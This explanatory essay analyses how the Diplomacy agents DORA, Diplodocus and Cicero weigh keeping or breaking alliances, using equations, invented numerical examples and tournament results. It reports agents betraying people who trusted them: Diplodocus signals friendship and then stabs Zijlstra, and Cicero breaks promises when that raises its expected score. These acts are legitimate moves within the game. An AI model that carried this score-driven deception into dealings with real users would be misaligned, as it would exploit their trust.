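An agent that has settled on the second signal scores $0.1 \times 2 = 0.2$ on average with people, while the first would score 1.8. More self-play won't fix this, because all the agent's copies use the second signal. A copy that tries the first gets 0 instead of 2, and training pushes it back. Early on, when the copies still use both signals, the more common one scores higher and takes over, so small chance differences at the start can decide which signal the agent settles on.

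A real game contains many such choices. If there were ten, each with two equally likely outcomes, two separate training runs would agree on all of them only once in 1,024 times. This would explain why each DORA did so badly among copies of the other. If one had simply been the better player, it should have scored above 14.3%, but both scored far below that.

Self-play agents have the same trouble in simpler games. *The Convention Gap* (2026) cites experiments from 2019 in which these agents failed with human partners in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. In one layout of its successor, Overcooked V2, self-play agents score 172 with the partner they trained with and 36 with a partner from another training run, according to baseline figures in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues, 2026).

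Chirra and colleagues had language models write programs that act as players and improve them using only self-play. Programs by Claude Fable 5.1 scored 200 on that layout with their own partner and 196 with programs from separate runs, so feedback from self-play doesn't have to produce private conventions. Unlike DORA, these models started with broad knowledge from their training and were told to work well with unknown partners. The two cooks also share one score, so neither can gain by betraying the other.

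### The agents of 2019 and 2020

Paquette, Lu and colleagues had already tried self-play in Diplomacy (*No Press Diplomacy*, 2019). They trained DipNet on more than 150,000 human games, then trained a copy of it further by self-play. Bakhtin and colleagues later reported that the copy became stronger among self-play agents but weaker among agents trained to imitate humans.

The original figures don't show the second part. The self-play agent won 14.0% of games outright against six imitators, while a lone imitator won 6.2% against six self-play agents. Their overall skill ratings did not differ significantly. When Gray and colleagues retested the self-play agent in 2020, it scored an above-average 18.9% against six DipNets. Against six copies of a different imitation agent, it scored 10.5%, compared with 11.6% for the original DipNet, a difference within the margin of error.

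Paquette and colleagues counted how often one player supported another's unit, and how often the attack or defence would have failed without that support. They ran 1,000 games for each model, with the same model playing all seven powers. After self-play, the share of support orders that went to other players rose from 7.4% to 9.1%, but the share of this support that made a difference fell from 10.2% to 5.3%. A clash with human conventions can't explain the decline, because the agents were playing with copies of themselves. Paquette and colleagues compare it to the decline in cooperation among simple learners in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The training reward may have contributed, since it gave the agent a point as soon as it captured a center.

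Two agents from 2020 stayed closer to human play. Anthony and colleagues at DeepMind started with an imitation policy and repeatedly trained it towards the best reply to its own earlier versions. In the three variants they compared, half of the candidate moves still came from the original imitation policy. These variants scored between 19% and 26% against six DipNets, in games without human players.

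SearchBot used no self-play training, and its search assumed that everyone would play like the human-trained policy after the current turn. Gray and colleagues report that it scored 26.6% in 116 anonymous games with people on webDiplomacy. That result isn't directly comparable to DORA's games with people, because the players and scoring rules differed. But SearchBot did well with people and very badly among DORAs, so an agent's strength depended heavily on which players it faced.

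### Impatience, or patience for other partners

DORA's poor results could mean that it never learned patience, or that it learned a kind that worked only with copies of itself. Its design does not favor short-term gains, since the value function predicts final scores and DORA had no extra reward for quick captures. The networks also take the latest orders as input, which gives them enough information for something like tit-for-tat.

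An agent can weigh the future properly and still betray players it should stay allied with. In the invented position from earlier, stabbing Germany is worth about $37.0 - 19.3p$ to England, where $p$ is the chance that Germany retaliates by joining Russia. Staying allied is worth 30.7 if the joint attack on Russia has an even chance of success. If DORA's copies retaliate 20% of the time, the stab is worth 33.1, so DORA learns to attack. But the stab is worth only 25.4 against people who retaliate 60% of the time, so DORA loses more than five points by following a rule that was correct in training.

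A reason to expect such a gap is that, on each turn, DORA's procedure looks for orders that raise each player's own predicted score. A copy will therefore take revenge only if the value function already predicts that revenge will raise its score, whereas human players sometimes take revenge even when it hurts their own position.

Bakhtin and colleagues had three Diplomacy experts review DORA's games with people, without telling them which agent they were judging. One found DORA tried to cooperate and gave fairly good supporting orders, but did not account for "vindictiveness over always playing best". As Turkey, it repeatedly seemed to expect Russia not to attack. Another expert wrote that it attacked too many players at once without considering that this would turn them against it. The third thought it picked fights it should have avoided and failed to cooperate with its neighbours.

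The first two judgments fit an agent that expects its partners to forgive. The third fits impatience just as well, and each expert saw only seven of DORA's games. The two DORAs scored low in each other's company, which suggests that each group of copies had working conventions that an outsider couldn't join. This counts against a complete failure to cooperate, but the conventions may have concerned matching orders on a single turn rather than keeping an alliance for years. To separate the two explanations, we would need to know how often DORA's copies stabbed each other and what the victims did next, but Bakhtin and colleagues report only the scores.

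## Diplodocus: planning anchored to human play

After DORA, the Meta team built Diplodocus, another agent for no-press Diplomacy. It also learned by self-play, but a penalty during training kept its play close to the way people play. In 2022 it came first in a tournament with human players. It could win their cooperation through its moves alone and could also betray them.

DORA had learned habits that people didn't share. An agent that only imitates people has a different weakness, because it tends to play worse than the people it copies. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from chess. The best model trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 was still hundreds of rating points weaker than those players. When the researchers let the model search a short way ahead while keeping it close to its own first guesses,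 it scored 88% against the same model without search. It also predicted human moves slightly better, with 54.3% correct instead of 53.2%, because people do some planning too.

### A penalty for unusual moves

For Diplomacy, Jacob and colleagues developed a planning method called piKL. Each player $i$ tries to maximise

$$\mathcal{U}_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) = u_i(\pi_i,\pi_{-i}) - \lambda_i\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_i \parallel \tau_i)$$

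Here $\pi_i$ is the player's policy, $\pi_{-i}$ represents the other players' policies, and $u_i$ is the player's expected score. The anchor policy $\tau_i$ comes from behavioural cloning, so it gives the probability that a person would make each move. The anchor strength $\lambda_i$ sets the size of the penalty for departing from $\tau_i$.

The KL divergence measures the size of the departure:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \parallel \tau) = \sum_a \pi(a)\,\ln\frac{\pi(a)}{\tau(a)}$$

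For each move $a$, the divergence compares the agent's probability of making the move with a person's, on a logarithmic scale. It then averages these comparisons, weighting each move by how likely the agent is to make it. If the two policies are identical, the divergence is zero. If the agent always makes the same move, the divergence is 0.69 when people make that move half the time and 6.9 when they make it once in a thousand times.

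The penalty depends on how people usually play, regardless of whether a move helps or harms a partner. It discourages a stab only where people seldom stab, and it discourages loyalty in positions where most people would attack.

A player's best policy depends on what the others do, and theirs depend on the player's, so piKL finds all the policies together by repetition:

1. A network trained on human games suggests up to 30 likely sets of orders for each player.
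2. Each player draws one set at random from its current policy.
3. For each player, the program works out what every candidate would have scored against the orders the others drew. A value function supplies the scores.
4. The program adds these results to a running average $Q_i(a)$ for each candidate and updates the player's policy.

The update rule, in the form that Bakhtin and colleagues use for Diplodocus, is

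$$\pi_i^{t}(a) \propto \exp\left(\frac{Q_i^{t-1}(a) + \lambda_i \ln \tau_i(a)}{\kappa_{t-1} + \lambda_i}\right)$$

where $t$ counts the repetitions. The term $\kappa$ keeps the policy from swinging too far while the averages rest on only a few draws, and it shrinks as the repetitions add up. Once it is negligible, the rule becomes

$$\pi_i(a) \propto \tau_i(a)\, e^{Q_i(a)/\lambda_i}$$

The policy therefore takes the probability that a person would play each move and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the move's expected score. When λ is high, these factors are nearly equal and the policy stays close to the anchor, but as λ falls, the factor for the best move becomes much larger than the others.

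Jacob and colleagues proved that the policy's distance from the anchor has an upper limit inversely proportional to λ. They also proved that the policies approach an equilibrium, but only in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss. As with DORA, there is no such guarantee for seven-player games.

### Supporting or stabbing an ally

Suppose an agent has a neighboring ally and three possible moves. The anchor policy assigns a probability of 0.80 to supporting the ally, 0.15 to a neutral move and 0.05 to a stab. The agent's expected final scores are 0.25 for support, 0.22 for the neutral move and 0.28 for the stab. These numbers are invented, and the example keeps the scores fixed, although in a real search they would change with the other players' policies.

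| Anchor strength λ | Support | Neutral move | Stab |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely high (pure imitation) | 80% | 15% | 5% |
| 0.1 | 82% | 11% | 7% |
| 0.01 | 44% | 0.4% | 55% |
| 0.003 | 0.1% | 0% | 99.9% |

At λ = 0.1, the stab's factor is $e^{2.8}$, or 16.4, and support's is $e^{2.5}$, or 12.2. That advantage is far too small to make the stab more likely than support, because people support the ally 16 times as often as they stab. The agent differs from pure imitation mainly in making the neutral move, the worst of the three, less often. At λ = 0.003, the same difference in score makes the stab's factor about 22,000 times as large as support's, and the stab becomes almost certain.

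The agent is more likely to stab than to support when

$$Q_{\text{stab}} - Q_{\text{support}} > \lambda \ln\frac{\tau_{\text{support}}}{\tau_{\text{stab}}}$$

If people favour support by 16 to 1, the logarithm is 2.77. At λ = 0.1, the stab would have to raise the agent's final score by about 28 percentage points, which hardly any single stab could do. The required gain falls to 2.8 points at λ = 0.01 and to less than 0.03 points at λ = 0.0001.

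Jacob and colleagues tested both kinds of setting in Diplomacy. At λ = 0.1, their agent predicted human orders about as well as the imitation agent did, and scored 1.4 times as much against six imitation agents. At λ = 0.001, it predicted human orders less well than the imitation agent but about 6% better than agents that searched without any anchor, and it scored about 5% more than those agents.

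They also drew the seven players of each game at random from a pool of eight agents. The agent with λ = 0.001 averaged 32.9%. A version using regret matching, the unanchored search method that DORA also used, averaged 31.3%, and the imitation agent averaged 7.9%. Most of the gain over imitation in this test came from search, and anchoring added little.

### Predicting different types of player

Using a single λ for everyone means modeling all players as making the same compromise between habit and calculation. Diplodocus instead uses an extension called DiL-piKL (distributional lambda piKL), in which each player draws a new λ from a fixed distribution at every iteration of the search. Bakhtin and colleagues interpret each value of λ as a type of player, from those with a high λ, who mostly follow human habits, to those with a low λ, who try to get the highest score. The distribution represents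 the agent's uncertainty about which type it is facing.

In its games, Diplodocus gave equal weight to λ values of 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 and 0.0001. If the partner in the example faced the same choice between support and a stab, Diplodocus would average over the four types and put the chance of a stab at about 66%. If the stab gained the partner only 0.1 points instead of 3, that chance would fall to about 32%, with most of that coming from the type with the lowest λ. The agent assigns a higher probability to an attack when a neighbour has more to gain from it, but it never treats even a habit-bound neighbour as completely safe.

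Diplodocus then chose its own move with λ = 0.0001. The spread is meant to predict people, and the best response to predicted human behaviour is usually different behaviour. If people occasionally leave a center undefended, for example, an agent should expect that mistake and exploit it without making the same mistake. The other players also don't know the agent's type, so the calculation has them respond to the whole range of types.

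The exception was the first turn, when λ ranged from 0.01 to about 0.3 and the agent played with 0.01. This made its openings more varied and more like people's.

BRBot, another agent from the same team, was trained only to maximise its score among players that followed the human policy exactly. An agent trained this way can come to rely on blunders that the imitation policy makes more often than real people do. Using a spread of types reduces this risk because the simulated players still have human habits but are less likely to make very costly mistakes.

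At λ = 0.0001, the anchor barely restrained Diplodocus's own choice, since a gain of less than 0.03 points was enough to overcome odds of 16 to 1 against a stab. When Diplodocus spared an ally, it was almost always because it predicted a lower score from attacking. Whether it held back therefore depended on how well it had learned in training to predict what other players would do after a betrayal.

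### Training among human-like copies

Diplodocus's training followed DORA's closely, with several changes. The value function and the proposal network, which suggests candidate orders, started from networks trained on human games instead of random weights. DiL-piKL replaced regret matching in each turn's search, and each copy chose its moves with a randomly drawn λ. The anchor policy stayed fixed throughout. Bakhtin and colleagues had trained it on roughly 46,000 webDiplomacy games, using only the moves of players in the top half of the ratings.

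The two versions of Diplodocus differed in the λ values of their training copies. Diplodocus-Low used 0.0001 and 0.1, and Diplodocus-High used 0.01 and 0.1. The names refer only to training, and both versions played their actual games with the settings described above.

The anchor can make betrayal less rewarding by making the copies sometimes take revenge even when it lowers their own expected score. Suppose England has stabbed Germany, revenge would lower Germany's expected score by two percentage points, and people in Germany's position still take revenge 60% of the time. A copy that only maximises its score would never take revenge. The piKL formula gives a copy with λ = 0.1 a 55% chance of taking revenge, one with λ = 0.01 a 17% chance, and one with λ = 0.0001 practically no chance.

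In the earlier example, a stab was worth $37.0 - 19.3p$ to England, where $p$ is the chance of retaliation. Staying allied was worth 30.7 if the joint attack on Russia had an even chance of success.

| Training partners | Chance of revenge | Value of the stab | What England learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure score-maximisers | 0% | 37.0 | Stab |
| Copies used for Diplodocus-Low | 27.6% | 31.7 | Stab |
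| Copies used for Diplodocus-High | 36.0% | 30.1 | Stay allied |
| Real people | 60% | 25.4 | Stay allied |

The example shows how an agent can learn restraint without any reward for loyalty, though with other invented numbers the two versions could learn the same thing. The anchor makes some of the agent's training partners vindictive, so the value function learns to predict worse results after a stab. These copies may still be more forgiving than people, so the agent can underestimate how much a stab will hurt its results.

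Another result suggests that the training mattered more than the search. Bakhtin and colleagues found that adding DiL-piKL search to networks trained only by imitation made little or no difference to their score against a pool of other agents, while adding it to networks trained with DiL-piKL improved the score greatly.

### Why a human starting point is not enough

A simpler remedy would be to start self-play from a human policy. Bakhtin and colleagues tried this in 2021, alongside DORA. They got the best results when they kept the human proposal network frozen during training and stopped early. That agent scored 36.3% against six copies of SearchBot, compared with 11.0% for DORA. But Jacob and colleagues found that it predicted only 37.8% of human orders correctly, while DORA predicted 29.1%, so it had not stayed very close to human play.

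Bakhtin and colleagues compared the methods more directly in 2022. They retrained the earlier agents with the same network design as Diplodocus and tested each one in a pool of eight other agents.

| Agent | Starting networks | Human influence during self-play | Score in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-Low | Human-trained | Anchor penalty | 29% |
| Diplodocus-High | Human-trained | Anchor penalty | 28% |
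| DNVI-NPU | Human-trained | Frozen proposal network | 20% |
| DNVI | Human-trained | None | 15% |
| DORA | Random | None | 13% |

Starting from networks trained on human play, as DNVI did, added only about two points over starting from scratch, and each score has a standard error of about one point. Five of the eight agents in the pool used DiL-piKL, which may have favoured Diplodocus.

At each stage of training, the researchers also measured how well each agent's policy predicted the orders in about 630 games held out of the human training data, and how it scored against six copies of HedgeBot, an agent that searches using human-trained networks. DNVI started from human play but drifted away from it during training. Diplodocus-High's score rose substantially while its predictions of human orders stayed accurate.

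The drift makes sense, because after the first step nothing in DNVI's training ties it to human play. If one copy gains by departing from a human habit, training reinforces the change, and the other copies then adapt to it. A human habit lasts only if it also works among the copies. The anchor penalty applies on every turn, so some of the copies keep following human habits even when those habits bring no gain.

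*Ad-Hoc Human-AI Coordination Challenge* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the cooperative card game Hanabi, where an agent trained without a penalty for departing from human play did worse the more closely its partner kept to human play. It also suggests that too strong a penalty might stop an agent from coping with new situations. *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) applies the idea to simulated driving, again with a fixed human-imitating policy as the anchor.

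### The tournament

Bakhtin and colleagues tested Diplodocus in a tournament of 200 no-press games with 62 human participants, from beginners to experts. Each game had one bot and six people, all anonymous. DORA's 50 games with people were part of this tournament, and BRBot and the two versions of Diplodocus also played 50 games each. The organisers paid participants by the hour instead of by results to discourage collusion.

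The players did not know which turn would be the last. At the start of each year from 1909 to 1912, the game had a 20% chance of ending at once, and from 1913 the chance was 40%. The players knew these odds, and the agents had trained with them. A stab in the fall therefore always left at least a 60% chance of another year in which the victim could hit back. A contractor who ran the games broke the rules by ending many of the first 80 or so too early, but the players still had no announced final turn to plan for.

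| Player | Rank by Elo | Elo | Average score | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | 1 | 181 | 27% | 50 |
| Best-ranked human | 2 | 162 | 25% | 13 |
| Diplodocus-Low | 3 | 152 | 26% | 50 |
| Human with the most games of those ranked in the top eight | 5 | 136 | 22% | 57 |
| BRBot | 6 | 119 | 23% | 50 |
| DORA | 32 | -20 | 13% | 50 |

The ranking covers the 43 participants, including the bots, who played at least five games. The Elo ratings account for opponents' strength and the advantage of starting as certain powers. Both versions of Diplodocus had a higher average score than every human who played more than two games. Two people who played fewer games did better, one with 35% over two games and the other with 29% in one.

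The standard error was four points for both versions of Diplodocus and for BRBot. The results show that Diplodocus could compete with expert players, but not that it was better than the best of them. They also don't clearly separate it from BRBot, although in the pool of agents Diplodocus scored 28% to 29% and BRBot scored 18%.

### How experts judged its alliances

A high score could come from good alliances or good tactics, and expert reviews help show which. The three experts who judged DORA's play also reviewed seven games by each of the other agents. Two chose Diplodocus-Low as the agent they would most like to cooperate with, and the third chose Diplodocus-High.

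In the clearest sign of restraint, the expert who preferred Diplodocus-High saw it leave weak allies alive even though its units were next to them and could easily have taken their centers. Since the anchor hardly limited its choice of move, the agent seems to have spared them because doing so had a higher expected score. It may have predicted that the allies would be more useful alive, or that its units could gain more elsewhere.

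Another expert thought the same agent could match people's support orders and signal with them as a human would. But it often kept offering an alliance to a player who was attacking it instead of looking for a more willing partner. The remaining expert rated its cooperation low and thought it was "very much in it for itself".

Opinions of Diplodocus-Low were just as divided. Two experts praised how it signalled to and supported other players, while the third found many of its support orders meaningless. One of the two also noticed that it seemed to reconsider its alliances every turn, sometimes throwing away goodwill before gaining anything from it.

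Diplodocus runs a new search every turn and stores no promise or plan from the turn before, though its networks do receive the current and previous boards and the recent orders. An alliance therefore lasts only as long as each new search favours it, which can still be many turns.

BRBot had a cruder version of the same fault. One expert said it signalled friendship to every other power at once, which made the signals uninformative, and still stabbed whenever it saw an opportunity. The experts' praise for Diplodocus suggests that more realistic training partners improved its choice of allies and signals. But each expert saw only seven games by any one agent, so some of the disagreement may be due to the particular games they saw.

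### Markus Zijlstra's games against Diplodocus

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of researchers' stories about surprising AI behaviour, includes an account by Markus Zijlstra of his experience with Diplodocus. Zijlstra is an expert player who helped develop Cicero. Two of his examples involve trust. In one, the agent relied on a neighbour, and in the other, a neighbour relied on the agent.

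Germany usually depends on armies, but Diplodocus built mainly fleets early in the game to attack Scandinavia. Fleets are little use for defending Germany, so the plan depended on France not attacking Germany's weak western border. Most French players didn't attack even when they could, because they thought a Germany full of fleets was no threat to them.

The fleets were thus a hard-to-fake signal of peaceful intentions, since a player can promise peace while massing armies at the border, but fleets can't move into inland France. Zijlstra thought the opening was a strong way to propose an alliance with France, and that experienced players could probably improve their average results by copying it. But he didn't play the full version, because he disliked the risk of throwing away a game he might otherwise do well in.

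Dharna and colleagues attribute the difference to each side's goals. The agent's training rewards a high average score, while people tend to give more weight to the worst outcome. Suppose a cautious opening reliably earns 20%, and the fleet opening earns 30% if France holds back but 5% if it attacks. The fleet opening has the higher average if France holds back more than 60% of the time. An agent trained among human-like players can learn to rely on France's restraint, whereas an agent trained against copies of itself that always punish an open border would learn to guard the border.

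In the other example, Diplodocus played Italy and Zijlstra played Austria. Early in the game, Diplodocus moved into one of Austria's home centers, which players of no-press Diplomacy would often take as an act of war. It then built two fleets and repeatedly ordered its units to support Zijlstra's units where they stood. These orders had no tactical purpose, and he read them as an offer to work together. When he began to cooperate and left himself slightly exposed, Diplodocus "immediately launched a crippling attack" on him.

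The agent could have behaved this way without planning from the start to deceive Zijlstra. Support orders that do nothing on the board can still make a human neighbour friendlier, and an agent trained among human-like players can learn that positions reached this way tend to turn out well. While Zijlstra was on guard, friendly orders could have the highest expected score. Once he lowered his guard, an attack had a higher expected score, and at λ = 0.0001 even a tiny advantage was enough for the agent to switch.

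The value function might also have learned that such signals often leave neighbours exposed, in which case the friendly orders would have been valuable partly because they made the attack possible. Zijlstra's account isn't enough to determine which explanation is right, and one remembered game doesn't show how often Diplodocus behaved this way. Either way, the same knowledge of human habits that let Diplodocus repair the relationship also helped it gain from ending it. The anchor made its signals understandable to people and led it to predict retaliation, but a victim crippled by a stab could do little to retaliate.

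## How Cicero chose between keeping and breaking an agreement

Unlike Diplodocus, which could judge its neighbours only by their moves, Cicero also exchanged messages with them, so it often reached the end of a turn with an agreement to keep or break. It recalculated its orders every time it sent or received a message, and submitted the latest version when the turn ended. An agreement could affect these orders only by changing the probabilities and predicted scores in the calculation, because the planner kept no list of promises.

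Suppose Cicero is playing England and has agreed with Germany to attack Russia together. Germany has written that it will leave Denmark empty to free a unit for the attack. Cicero can support Germany as agreed or take Denmark.

### Predicting the other players

The calculation starts from an anchor policy, as in Diplodocus, but Cicero's anchor also depends on the conversation. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a language model on about 40,000 games in which people exchanged messages. The model learned to predict all seven players' orders from the board, the recent orders and the messages that one player had sent and received. When Germany writes that it will leave Denmark, the anchor should give more weight to German orders that leave Denmark and to English orders that fit England's replies.

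For each player, the planner draws 30 likely sets of orders from the anchor and adds 30 that a second policy rates highly. The second policy was trained through self-play and doesn't use messages, so it can supply good moves that people tend to overlook. The planner then keeps the 35 sets to which the anchor gives the highest probability. Other players can add to the options by making a proposal. In a Reddit Q&A in December 2022, one of Cicero's developers, posting under the shared name MetaAI_Official, wrote that Cicero evaluates even an unexpected suggestion and plays it if it is good.

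Diplodocus worked out the policies of all seven players together. That would go wrong with private messages, because Russia would appear to adjust to an English and German plan that it had never heard about. Cicero therefore runs the DiL-piKL search separately with each of the other six players. In the run for Germany, the planner repeats these steps 256 times:

1. It draws an anchor strength λ for England and another for Germany, and then draws orders for both from their current policies.
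2. It fills in the other five players' orders from the self-play policy.
3. It works out the resulting position and gets a predicted final score for each player from the value function.
4. It makes the orders that score well more likely, subject to the penalty for departing from the anchor.

λ takes one of six equally likely values from 0.001 to 0.3. The planner raises these values when the position is volatile, because people then seem to respond less to small differences in score. On the first turn it multiplies them by ten, to vary the openings as Diplodocus did.

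Cicero has no separate way to detect lies, so it also uses this spread of λ values to allow for broken promises. Suppose that after Germany's message, the anchor gives a 90% chance that Germany will keep its word. If breaking it would raise Germany's final score by only 0.1 percentage points, the piKL formula, averaged over the six λ values, gives about a 13% chance that Germany will break it. If Germany would gain three percentage points, the chance rises to about 53%. So Cicero relies less on a promise when the player who made it has more to gain from breaking it.

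The separate runs leave out what the other players have arranged among themselves. For example, Germany may have agreed to support France into either the Ruhr or Munich, in messages Cicero can't read. If each of them is equally likely to pick either region, predicting their orders separately gives only a 50% chance that they match. The self-play policy predicts all the players' orders jointly and might put that chance at 90%.

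The planner uses this policy to correct its predictions. It draws 1,000 combinations of orders from the separate predictions and weights each combination $a$ by

$$w(a) = \frac{\pi_{RL}(a)}{\prod_j \pi_{RL}(a_j)}$$

where $\pi_{RL}$ is the self-play policy, $a_j$ is player $j$'s part of the combination, and $j$ runs over everyone except Cicero. In the example, each matching pair of orders has a joint probability of 45%, compared with 25% if the two players chose independently, so it gets a weight of 1.8. Each mismatched pair gets 0.2. After the correction, Cicero expects a properly supported attack nine times out of ten.

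### Choosing its own orders

Cicero then picks the orders $a$ that maximise

$$u(a) + 0.003\,\ln\tau(a)$$

where $u(a)$ is its expected final score against the predicted orders of the others, and $\tau(a)$ is the anchor's probability that a person with the same board and messages would play $a$. The choice between supporting and stabbing an ally from the discussion of Diplodocus, with the same invented numbers, comes out like this:

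| England's orders | Anchor probability τ | Expected score u | 0.003 · ln τ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support Germany | 0.80 | 0.2500 | -0.0007 | 0.2493 |
| Neutral move | 0.15 | 0.2200 | -0.0057 | 0.2143 |
| Take Denmark | 0.05 | 0.2800 | -0.0090 | 0.2710 |

Cicero stabs Germany. It always takes the option with the highest total, so it would do the same every time these numbers came up.

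People favour support by 16 to 1 here, so the penalty is larger for a stab than for support by $0.003 \times \ln 16$, or 0.0083. It therefore prevents only stabs that gain less than about 0.83 percentage points. This is 30 times the protection that Diplodocus's setting gave, but still very little. A firmer agreement would make a stab look less human-like and so raise the odds. At 1,000 to 1, the penalty would outweigh a gain of up to 2.1 points. Preventing the three-point stab in the table would require odds of about 22,000 to 1.

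Bakhtin and colleagues similarly write that the small λ made Cicero prefer orders consistent with its dialogue when several options had similar predicted values. The candidate list may restrain Cicero a little more, since Cicero never scores a stab that the anchor ranks below 35 other options.

A friendly conversation can even make a stab more attractive. Suppose taking Denmark leads to a final score of 31% if Germany has left it empty and 21% if not. With a 70% chance that it is empty, the stab is worth 28%, as in the table. If Germany's promise raises that chance to 90%, the stab is worth 30%. The promise can also make support more valuable, because the joint attack on Russia is then more likely to work. The net effect therefore depends on the position. But the action rule assigns no value to Germany's trust itself. If Cicero turns down a stab that looks clearly profitable on the board,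 the reason must be in the expected score $u$.

### How the value function can make a stab costly

The planner looks only one turn ahead. Later events, including Germany's revenge, affect the choice only through the value function's prediction of the final scores. The network behind this function receives the present and previous boards, the recent orders, the season, the year, the number of units each player may build, and the scoring system. Its input also indicates whether the game allows messages, but doesn't include the messages themselves.

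Bakhtin and colleagues had the results of only about 100,000 human games, and the result of a whole game is weak evidence of the value of any one position along the way. They therefore trained the network further by self-play, in which copies of it play each other. To avoid DORA's problem with conventions that people don't share, they kept the copies' play close to human play throughout. Noam Brown, one of the lead researchers, wrote in the MetaAI_Official answers that methods based purely on self-play had failed to anticipate retaliation, for example, and that human data allowed the team to find strong policies that also took account of how people play.

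The training is much like that of Diplodocus, but with λ fixed at 0.03. If the copies often retaliate against a hostile move, the value function learns to predict a lower score for the player who made it.

Earlier, revenge on England would have set Germany back two percentage points, but people in Germany's place took revenge 60% of the time. A copy with λ = 0.03 would take revenge about 44% of the time. The stab would then be worth $37.0 - 19.3 \times 0.44$, or about 28.6%, to England. Staying allied is worth 30.7% if the joint attack on Russia has a 50% chance of success, so Cicero would keep the agreement. The penalty on unusual orders would hardly matter.

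If the front against Russia were frozen, staying allied would be worth only 24.4%, and Cicero would stab its ally, expecting to gain about four points. Against real people, who take revenge 60% of the time in this example, it would gain about one point. Cicero, like Diplodocus, can therefore underestimate how much it loses by betraying an ally.

The idea that Cicero's restraint came from its value function is an inference from the design, supported by the developers' own account. Bakhtin and colleagues report tests of the value function, but these measure overall scores, which could improve through better tactics as well as better estimates of retaliation.

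Cicero's action rule gave little weight to revenge. If humans preferred revenge 60 to 40, the rule added only 0.12 percentage points to the value of retaliating, so Cicero would retaliate only if doing so lowered its expected value by less than that. Brown wrote that when every option had the same expected value, for instance in a hopeless position, Cicero would play in a human-like way, which could include retaliating.

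*On the Diplomacy AI*, a 2022 blog post by Zvi Mowshowitz, reaches a similar conclusion from a video of one person playing against six bots. Mowshowitz writes that the bots retaliated for earlier stabs far less than people would, and that the human player could exploit this. In anonymous games, Cicero could benefit from its opponents' fear of revenge without the disadvantages of actually retaliating. This advantage would shrink if players could recognise Cicero.

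### Training for players who coordinate

A betrayed player is more dangerous when another player helps them retaliate. If Germany and Russia agree on where to attack England, their support orders will match, whereas players who have to guess each other's plans will often waste their moves. The method used for Diplodocus treated each player's choice as independent of the others', so it would tend to underestimate coordinated attacks.

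Simulating conversations in every training game would have been extremely expensive. Bakhtin and colleagues instead used the traces that conversations leave in people's orders. They trained an anchor policy to predict the orders of all seven players together, so that it would reproduce the way allies' moves fit each other. In self-play, the probability of a combination of orders $a$ is then

$$p(a) \propto \tau(a)\exp\left(\frac{\sum_i Q_i(a_i)}{\lambda}\right)$$

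where $\tau(a)$ is the human probability of the whole combination and $Q_i(a_i)$ is player $i$'s expected score from its own part of it. Each copy still pursues only its own score, but the copies coordinate about as people do after private talks, without exchanging any messages. The real program only approximates this formula, because seven players with 35 options each have more than ten billion combinations.

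To test the method, the team gave one agent different value functions and had it play against six imitation agents. A single joint policy chose the orders of all six, so they could coordinate. The team also tested the agent in a pool of agents that searched for their moves independently.

| How the value function learned | Score against six coordinating agents | Score among independent agents |
|---|---|---|
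| Imitation, players treated separately | 45% | 17% |
| Imitation, players treated jointly | 46% | 15% |
| Self-play with Diplodocus's method | 47% | 26% |
| Correlation-aware self-play (Cicero) | 55% | 22% |

The new method scored eight points higher than the old one when the other players coordinated and four points lower when they did not. The margins of error are about one point. People coordinate, so the first comparison is probably the better guide to games with people, although its opponents were bots.

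The team also checked that self-play had preserved the coordination. In this test, one policy controlled six players against a single searching agent. The six scored 47% when the policy chose each player's orders separately and 52% when it chose them jointly. After self-play, the joint policy scored 54%.

It's harder to tell how this affected Cicero's loyalty. Better coordination makes revenge more effective and a lasting alliance more productive, and both are reasons to keep an agreement. But it also helps England and France divide Germany between them. The test shows that the value function accounted for coordination, but not which of these effects was larger.

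### What the value function leaves out

Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation that Cicero considered dialogue only in terms of the current turn's moves. Its value function could still predict retaliation, because that prediction depends on moves.

Suppose England takes Denmark after promising Germany that it wouldn't. In another game, England makes the same attack from the same position but has promised nothing. The boards and orders are identical, so the value function must predict the same final scores. A human playing Germany would probably be angrier about the broken promise. Cicero's calculation can include the harm such an attack typically does to England's results, but it can't include any extra harm from having lied.

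The network can still use some of a partnership's history. It receives the latest orders and the previous board, so it can distinguish a stab by a player who supported Germany last turn from another attack in an ongoing war. It is unknown whether the network learned to predict a harsher response to the stab.

Messages can still affect later turns, and Cicero can respond to those effects once they appear. If Germany writes angrily after losing Denmark, that message becomes part of the anchor's input on the next turn and raises the predicted chance of a German attack. England can then defend itself, but it did not account for this risk when it chose to attack. The anchor also usually reflects only recent messages. Emily Dinan, another of the developers, explained in the MetaAI_Official answers that the models typically received only a few turns of conversation. A promise from 1902 would therefore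 no longer directly affect Cicero's choice in 1906.

Cicero's search chose only the current turn's orders, and a model that imitated human players filled in the plans for later turns. Cicero could still write about the future, because people in its training games did so. Meta AI's *Cicero AI negotiates persuades and cooperates with people* describes a demonstration game in which Cicero asked one player for immediate support and urged another to consider an alliance later on. Such publicity can give the impression that Cicero planned its alliances far ahead, but it did not choose these proposals by comparing how different messages would affect an alliance over several years.

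### An offer to stop fighting

One example in the *Science* article shows how a conversation could change what Cicero did within a turn. Cicero, playing France, is stuck in a fight with England that both would benefit from ending. It offers to end the fight so that England can focus on Russia while France turns to Italy. The researchers then ran the planner with three different replies from England.

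| England's reply | What Cicero predicted or ruled out | What Cicero did |
|---|---|---|
| Agrees to leave the English Channel if France's fleet returns to the North Atlantic | An 85% chance that England's fleet withdraws to the North Sea | Withdrew its fleet as agreed and began moving its armies away from the coast |
| Refuses, saying that it can't trust France not to stab it | About a 90% chance that England attacks | Attacked Edinburgh with its fleet and kept its armies on the coast |
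| Agrees, but only if France moves its armies out of Kiel and Holland | Leaving Kiel and Holland would make France too vulnerable | Withdrew its fleet but kept its armies on the coast |

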